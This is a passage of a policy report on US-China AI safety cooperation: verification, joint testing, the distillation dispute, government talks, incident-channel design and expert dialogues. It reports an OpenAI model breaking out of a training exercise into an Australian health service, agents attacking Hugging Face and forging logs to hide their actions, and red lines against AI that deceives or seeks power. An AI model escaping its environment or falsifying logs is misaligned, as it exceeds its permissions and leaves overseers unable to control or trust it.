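| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Has many uses, some of them harmful |
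| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Can require sensitive expertise and methods that also improve models |

Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because the parties can decide in advance what they will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed computing limit without revealing how the model works. But inspectors in a data centre could still see its security systems, and a partner who helped write the verification software could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing such software in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

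Protocols have the lowest risk grades throughout. If the United States and China agree to call an agent's escape from a test environment an "incident", neither learns how to build a better agent. The danger is more political, because governments and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests. The paper gives the example of China enforcing standards on foreign companies after Chinese organisations had pushed those standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but it treats such misuse as an exception.

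Evaluations are riskier because testers need to get a model's best performance out of it to find out how dangerous it could be, and what they learn can improve the model in ordinary use. Telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later put the instruction into the standing prompts of some reasoning models. A developer who wanted a model to have a dangerous ability could also use a precise test of that ability to measure progress. A partner could use shared computers to build something harmful, but the other side would be more likely to notice than if the partner had used its own.

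These grades are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how much a rival gains from each kind of work. Scott Singer, one of the paper's 22 authors, supports talks with China. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area. This gap is important because low risk and low benefit can have the same cause. China cannot learn a new safety technique from a protocol that only records shared knowledge, though the protocol can make warnings easier to understand. A joint evaluation is riskier partly because each side would learn more from it.

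### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons. Soviet engineers could fit the locks to their own weapons without knowing American codes or warhead designs, so the United States could keep both secret.

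A lock makes a weapon safer without making it more powerful. A country gains by fitting locks to its weapons whatever its rival does, as in the 2.5 case of the earlier two-country example.

More complicated safeguards are harder to share. Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, some of which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his finding that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

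Some AI precautions are easy to explain to a competitor, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. But developers build many of the most important safeguards into the model through training, so explaining these fully would reveal how they train it. For much the same reason, Knight and Singer's proposal excludes safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings.

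### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but disagreement over verification delayed its ratification. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They decided to try the competing methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The United States set off one in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union another at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both sides measured each explosion on site.

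To measure a bomb's yield, or explosive force, the Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which used an electrical cable placed within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. The Soviet scientists preferred to measure the earth's tremors from many miles away (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The American method was therefore much more intrusive, at least in where the instruments had to go.

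Each side gave the other access to a test site, a look at its instruments and a measurement of the yield. The Soviets let the American team bring its own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. Neither side needed to know the design of the other's bomb to measure its yield. An American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that the Nevada explosion was only meant to demonstrate the monitors, so the visitors were not watching a new weapon being tested. After the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was promoting its own method, but the treaty's ratification in 1990 suggests that the two governments had resolved their dispute.

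Some participants valued the contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

The experiment is a fairly good precedent for research on verifying AI agreements. The amount of computing used in a training run is a little like the yield of a bomb, because inspectors could in principle measure it without seeing the model's design. But an underground explosion happens once, in one place, and shakes the ground far away, while training produces no such signal. Both Cold War powers also had mature arsenals that belonged to their governments, whereas private companies own most frontier models and China is still trying to catch up.

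Political conditions in 1988 were also unusually good. The experiment came out of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, so it is weak evidence that technical work can begin while relations are bad. The sharing of the locks is stronger evidence, because it happened in the tense years around the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### An exchange on biological testing

Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese one each want to know whether a new AI model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The American laboratory offers to describe its method. It recruits people with similar scientific training and gives them the same practical task, using harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Half can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Graders mark the work without knowing who had the model.

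The Americans keep their questions and results secret. The Chinese laboratory writes its own questions and tests its own model.

The most useful thing the Chinese laboratory learns may be how many people to recruit. If 20 percent of people succeed without the model and 40 percent succeed with it, testers with ten people in each group would expect two successes against four, a difference that could easily be luck. By the usual statistical standards, they would need roughly 80 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A laboratory that didn't know this could run a small trial, find no clear difference and release a dangerous model in good faith.

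| Information | Shared? | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Design and size of the trial | Yes | How to find out whether its own model helps |
| General marking rules | Yes | What counts as success, but also how to measure progress towards a dangerous model |
| Ways to get a model's best performance | Only published ones | How to test more thoroughly, but also how to improve its model |
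| Questions and task instructions | No | Which steps experts consider hardest |
| Results | No | How capable the model is and where its safeguards fail |

The American laboratory learns less at first. If the Chinese testers comment on the method, the American laboratory may find weaknesses in its own trial and see which dangers the testers take seriously. The exchange makes both laboratories more competent, but neither learns whether the other's model is dangerous, or even whether the other ran the test.

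Bucknall and colleagues mention that testing in a secure computing environment could provide some assurance. Early experiments suggest that such an environment can keep the testers' data private. The American laboratory could load its questions, the Chinese developer could load its model, and both would see only whether the model had passed. They would still have to trust the hardware, so this kind of test depends on progress in verification.

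The exchange without a shared test is less likely to expose secrets than the "moderate" grade suggests. That grade reflects the specialist knowledge needed to test for weapons and cyberattacks. Most of that knowledge is in the test questions, and a description of the trial without them is closer to a protocol.

### The dispute over distillation

The dispute over distillation, or training one model on a stronger one's outputs, concerns a transfer of capability that required no cooperation between governments. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the Trump administration accused the company of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios defended using distillation to make models smaller and more efficient. He objected to "large-scale, covert" copying intended to steal American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws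 new AI line on China* (2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took the accusation much further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly avoided regional restrictions by using unofficial resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and described DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading, because it left out the true cost of the data.

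At least one detail in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't disprove the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

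In July China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, it called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

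Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Both governments therefore accept distillation as a technique but disagree about when it becomes theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

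They also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common but not how much it contributes.

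One of those papers shows how little data distillation can use. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model further. They warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

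Training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, has clearly helped Chinese developers. To measure its effect properly, a company would have to train the same model twice, with and without those outputs, and compare the results. Without such a comparison, Washington's claim that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed is unproven. American officials have an interest in attributing the narrower gap to copying, while people close to Chinese companies have an interest in crediting their engineers.

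### How the dispute affects sharing

Distillation makes joint tests of American models harder to arrange, because a safety tester sends a model thousands of difficult questions and keeps the answers, much as someone distilling the model does. A large evaluation could easily produce as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used. An American developer could run the questions itself and give Chinese testers only the scores, but the testers would have to trust that it had reported them honestly.

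One of the advisory's recommendations could also spoil independent safety research. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to subtly alter a model's responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. If a company mistook a Chinese safety researcher for a distiller, the researcher might publish wrong results without knowing that the responses had been altered.

The military uses of distillation make the risk more serious. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters report, describes a review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese defence systems. American officials therefore have reason to worry about who will see the answers from a joint test, even if all the participants work on safety.

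But distillation weakens the case against sharing testing methods. If Chinese companies already obtain billions of tokens through resellers, a description of how to run a biological trial adds very little to their models' abilities. Refusing to share it would leave those models almost as capable and possibly less safe. American companies can protect their outputs by controlling access to their models while still discussing how to design tests.

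Official contact continued after the accusation. China rejected the claim shortly before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and the two governments announced their AI dialogue later that month.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

McGuire considers any agreement limiting Chinese AI impossible to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they examined ways to verify three kinds of policy and found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that governments could often make up for this with more access, for example by letting inspectors into data centres.

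Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors with that access could learn about a data centre's hardware and its vulnerabilities while checking something else. The methods that governments could use soonest are therefore among the most likely to expose secrets. Checks built into the chips might reveal less, and some proposed designs would work with any kind of AI chip. But this research is at an early stage, and the devices would have to resist physical tampering.

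*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six layers of verification. Researchers have suggested many separate mechanisms but have paid less attention to how they would work together. This matters because mechanisms can cover each other's weak points or, if combined badly, create new vulnerabilities.

Combining several weak checks can make cheating much easier to catch if the checks are independent. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of six independent checks has only a 30 percent chance of catching a cheat. The chance that all six fail is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent, so the system catches the cheat about 88 percent of the time. But if all six rely on the same chip and the cheat has a backdoor into it, they could all fail together.

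Neither government could yet be confident of detecting a rival's secret violations of an agreement to slow frontier AI development. They could still study how to detect violations together before agreeing on any limits, as American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments before the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force. Developing verification tools jointly would give both sides more reason to trust them, provided each could check for backdoors inserted by the other.

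### The argument that research leaks anyway

Supporters of cooperation can also argue that much of this caution is pointless, because Chinese scientists can already read what American companies and universities publish. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives this some support. It describes safety research as separate from performance research, and says that companies are often willing to release safety work on evaluations and on tracing the origin of content. But the two kinds of research can overlap, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

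The argument is strong for methods that are already public. An American who explains a published trial design to Chinese colleagues may save them time and mistakes, but gives them little they could not have found themselves. The argument is much weaker for techniques that companies keep secret. Even if those would leak eventually, the delay matters when the best Chinese model is only about three months behind, because a secret that takes two months to leak would protect an American company for most of that gap.

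## What US-China government talks have produced

American and Chinese officials have held two known formal sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents also discussed AI in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026. The main practical result is an agreement to set up an incident channel. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working.

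### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their delegations met on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes both delegations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration.

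The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of AI and its misuse, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including the chip controls. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two governments issued no joint statement and did not agree on any projects.

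The choice of delegations helps explain why Geneva stalled. The American experts came to compare technical risks. Diplomats responsible for China's overall relations with the United States led the Chinese side, and the most pressing AI issue in those relations was export controls. Geopolitechs compares Beijing's approach to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which dealt with a technical subject but also helped to steady the relationship. Diplomats with that task have much more reason to complain about chip controls than to discuss how to test a model for biological risks.

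The mismatch was only partial, since the supporting Chinese agencies included the country's main AI regulator. Timing also mattered. The two governments later agreed to a second round, but it had not taken place when Biden left office, and the Trump administration showed little interest at first. The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons came six months after the Geneva talks. Contact between the delegations may have helped produce it, though they had agreed on nothing so specific.

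### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing put official talks back on the agenda two years later, although only China formally announced the new dialogue at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some. He said they were hard to set up "when we are competing with each other".

Bessent expected discussions of his proposed protocol on non-state groups to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Logogram. Eight weeks would have ended in mid-July. Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), and the first known formal session took place about eighteen weeks after the summit. The agreements that followed did not mention such a protocol.

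Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April explains Washington's interest in the dialogue better than the account given by Chinese state media and commentators. According to Asia Times, they said the Trump administration feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries joined China in an AI partnership in Shanghai in July. The dates do not fit this account well, because the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before the partnership.

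The May summit produced an intention to talk but no published agenda. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina, the editors called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Reuters reported on 4 September that the two countries were preparing the first formal talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September, but the meeting covered trade as well as AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence.

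According to Global Times, the same round of consultations covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating an incident channel in the AI part of the talks.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua listed eight agreed outcomes, with AI seventh. The governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

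Washington and Beijing each published a version of the AI agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They are nearly identical but differ in three details:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
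| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Beijing kept the old name in its own text. Using different names does no harm if both governments mean the same systems. They still have to agree on what counts as an incident, which will be harder than agreeing on a name.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Trump had told reporters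 that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

An incident channel is much less demanding, since neither government has to slow its companies down, and this is probably why they could agree on it.

### Who leads the talks

The agencies in charge have changed almost completely since Geneva.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury, with the US Trade Representative |
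| Chinese lead | A foreign ministry department | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Technical officials | American AI safety officials; Chinese agencies in support | None in the published accounts |
| Place of AI | The only subject | One subject in trade consultations |

The two sides are now better matched. Each is led by a senior economic official who has access to his president and can settle practical questions that a department head in Geneva would have had to refer to superiors. But neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that tests models. Unless someone with knowledge of testing joins them, the new dialogue could have enough authority but too little expertise, the reverse of the problem in Geneva.

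Putting AI in the trade consultations also makes it easier to bargain over safety. A Chinese negotiator who wants looser chip controls could raise them with Bessent in the same meeting, because he speaks publicly about the controls even though the Commerce Department runs them.

Which Chinese government body is responsible for the dialogue is not entirely clear from outside. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue's first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the competent department without naming it. The ministry had led the Geneva talks and announced the May agreement, but her answer suggests that it no longer controlled the schedule.

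### Shenzhen and the November date

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments still had not announced a date for the next exchange.

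Trump and Xi met on 19 November, with He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi among the Chinese participants. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

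The next day Bessent called the presidents' understanding on military AI one of the trip's main achievements and said the rivalry would not affect it. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. He reported no exchange of testing methods.

Whether the dialogue met in November as promised is unconfirmed. The governments could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, because Bessent had said the conversation would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met privately in Shenzhen. But if the promise meant a working session on testing and incidents, there is no public evidence that the two sides held one. Xi told Trump that communication between their teams "must keep up", perhaps hinting that it was lagging. The presidents' next chance to settle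 the matter is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

EconoTimes noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

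### The channel that Godek and Elmgren propose

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would settle these questions in advance. It would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other government of an incident.
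4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A recent case shows what each function would add. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have known from shared definitions whether to report a harmless intrusion, and from the notification procedure whom to call and how soon. Engineers could have established in the review how the model got out of its exercise, and other laboratories could have learned through the routine exchanges how to prevent a repeat.

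Under Godek and Elmgren's proposal, a coordinating group with appointed leaders would run the body. Subgroups would bring together technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The companies matter because they are likely to notice an accident first. The proposal would leave physical military AI systems, such as drones, to existing defence channels, which the two governments would adapt.

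Elmgren and Clarissa Koh had already described a simpler notification channel in Logogram. They suggested that the State Department, which already runs a centre for exchanging notices about nuclear weapons, run the American side with technical support from CAISI, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run the Chinese side. None of these agencies led the September talks, but Bessent and He could still hand the channel to them. This would address the shortage of expertise without changing who leads the dialogue.

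Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Under that definition, the Australian intrusion would not qualify, and the July attack on Hugging Face might not either. A high threshold keeps the channel free for emergencies, but officials would rarely use it, and it would exclude near misses, from which they could learn a good deal. This is a reason to pair the emergency channel with routine exchanges, as both proposals do.

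### The record of the maritime talks and hotlines

Godek and Elmgren's model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss ship and aircraft safety. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The agreement has lasted for more than 28 years, which supports their conclusion, although the meetings have not been reliable.

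On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The maritime agreement was less useful during the crisis than afterward, when officials met under it in September to discuss the collision.

In December 2020 Chinese officers did not attend a scheduled maritime meeting after a dispute over the agenda. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime meetings and two other sets of military talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. The maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts.

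Emergency lines between the two countries have a worse record. According to Logogram, Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries went unused during Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. That line also requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, so an automated cyberattack could be over before the two sides spoke.

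The Belgrade bombing is the closest of these cases to an AI accident. Washington said it had hit the embassy by mistake and wanted to explain, but many people in China believed the attack was deliberate. The hotline did not help in the first hours because nobody in Beijing picked up. Chinese leaders may have wanted to show anger, or to agree among themselves before responding. Either motive could recur after an AI incident.

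Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run the channel, because governments often suspend military contacts to show displeasure. That seems sensible but may not be enough, because the current dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and Washington and Beijing quarrel over trade at least as often as over Taiwan. A channel with its own staff and a fixed schedule would be more likely to survive a tariff dispute than one that depends on the next round of trade talks.

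### How much a warning can reveal

Suppose AI agents from one country break into a power company's network in the other. The victim's government does not know whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. From past experience, it puts the chance of an attack at 40 percent, a figure invented for this example.

Out of 100 such intrusions, 60 would be accidents and 40 would be attacks. Suppose the country responsible sends a warning after 80 percent of accidents and 20 percent of attacks, since some attackers will pretend to be innocent. The victim would then receive 56 warnings, 48 about accidents and 8 about attacks, so a warning would lower the chance that an intrusion was an attack from 40 percent to 14 percent.

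The victim would hear nothing after 12 accidents and 32 attacks, so silence raises the chance that the incident was an attack to 32 in 44, or 73 percent.

If attackers sent warnings as often as innocent countries did, the victim would learn nothing from a warning and the chance would stay at 40 percent. Warnings would also be less useful if governments often failed to notice their own accidents. If they warned after only 30 percent of accidents, and attackers still warned 20 percent of the time, the victim would learn very little whether or not it received a warning.

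| How often warnings follow | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of accidents, 20% of attacks | 14% | 73% |
| 80% of accidents, 80% of attacks | 40% | 40% |
| 30% of accidents, 20% of attacks | 31% | 43% |

A channel can also increase mistaken retaliation. Suppose a government retaliates whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than not. Without a channel, it would put the chance of an attack at 40 percent every time and never retaliate. With the channel in the first row, it would retaliate after all 44 silences, 12 of which followed accidents. Without a channel, a more aggressive government that retaliates when the chance is above 30 percent would respond to all 100 intrusions, including the 60 accidents. The channel would cut its mistaken retaliations from 60 to 12.

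### Designing a channel that both sides can believe

The most useful warnings would contain information that an attacker would want to withhold, such as a technical description that lets the victim find the intruding agents and block them. An attacker could send an apology as easily as an innocent government could, but sending such a description would help defeat its own attack. The victim could also check within hours whether the description was correct. The two governments could agree on a standard form for these warnings, covering the time of the accident, the systems affected, the traces the agents leave and the steps that stop them.

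An attacker could still disclose part of an operation to protect the rest. Innocent governments might also hesitate to send so much detail, because it could reveal weaknesses in an American or Chinese company's systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would suit routine contact, but a warning after a serious intrusion may need to reveal more to be convincing.

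Governments can warn each other only about accidents they know of. Logogram describes both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents as underdeveloped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs to hide their actions, so even a company that wanted to report promptly might not find out in time. Rules requiring companies to monitor their agents and report escapes to their own government would therefore give governments more information to share through the international channel. Each country could adopt such rules without waiting for the other.

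The two sides also need to agree that if the victim asks a question on the same line, the other government will send at least a holding reply, such as confirmation that officials are investigating. An innocent government that had missed the accident would then have a chance to look for it before the victim drew a conclusion. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping accusations and arguments about who was responsible out of the channel, which should make officials more willing to answer.

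Regular test messages would show that the equipment worked and that someone was on duty, but they would not have solved the problem in 1999 and 2001, which was political. A government could reduce that problem by authorising its duty officers in advance to acknowledge messages and pass on technical facts without waiting for the leadership to take a position. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether its officers will have that authority.

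## What unofficial meetings of experts achieve

American and Chinese officials held no known formal session on AI between May 2024 and September 2026, but scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries kept meeting. In that period, leading scientists met three times through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing held at least three rounds of a separate dialogue.

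Supporters of unofficial meetings argue that governments often stop talking for reasons unrelated to AI, while the technology keeps changing. They also think experts can go into more detail than diplomats. For example, Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024) argues that rules on autonomous weapons would work only if each side understood how the other's armed forces would carry them out. The article's example of success is fentanyl. Biden and Xi reached a political agreement, then unofficial talks and police cooperation followed, with experts helping on the details. It is harder to show that experts can influence what leaders decide.

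### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, runs the series. Later signatories of IDAIS statements include the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of Zhipu, a researcher from Anthropic, and Xue Lan.

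| Meeting | Main concern | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for advanced AI | An international safety body, evidence of safety from developers, global research funds |
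| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, safer designs |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled attacks by non-state groups | Testing before release, delays where needed, stronger defences |

The first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, was close to the shared responsibility principle. The scientists wrote that governments, especially those of leading AI nations, had a responsibility to prevent worst-case outcomes. In Venice they asked for much more. Their recommendations, printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, included safety research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, but nothing on that scale exists.

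The London meeting opened ten days after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The participants predicted that non-state groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wrote that leading AI countries, the United States and China in particular, had a special responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. Its main requests are:

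- Governments should urgently protect critical infrastructure, and leading AI countries should build their own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities.
- Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The law should enforce these thresholds.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access, so that they can repair flaws, and check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous models.
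- Leading AI countries should share technical signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another.
- Developers of open-weight models should work on removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data, and governments should require screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is more discreet and deals with national security. It began in October 2019 and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, said at a Brookings event (2025) that he had led the American delegation for the past couple of years. Xiao Qian, who later published her own agenda for the official talks, takes part for Tsinghua.

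The participants discuss how each country decides to use AI in military systems and whether both could accept common limits. By spring 2024 they had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and stay under appropriate human control, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Sisson and other members of both delegations later wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In 2026 Brookings also published a report on the risks from non-state groups.

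Supporters say the dialogue helped prepare for official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting of May 2024, and an article on China-US Focus, a commentary site, calls unofficial dialogues "an important foundation". The order of events is consistent with their claim, but neither source names an official who acted on the participants' advice.

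One participant's account of the official Geneva meeting also counts against the claim. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Nine rounds of unofficial talks had not prevented that. The dialogue may have made the governments more willing to meet, but diplomats still had to agree on what to discuss.

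### Shared vocabulary

The dialogue's most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. The teams put the two countries' definitions side by side so that readers can see where they differ, having decided that negotiating a single definition of each term might hide their disagreements. Brookings (2024) published the first terms that August and had added ten more by January 2026. The work is slow. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, but both sides defined only nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

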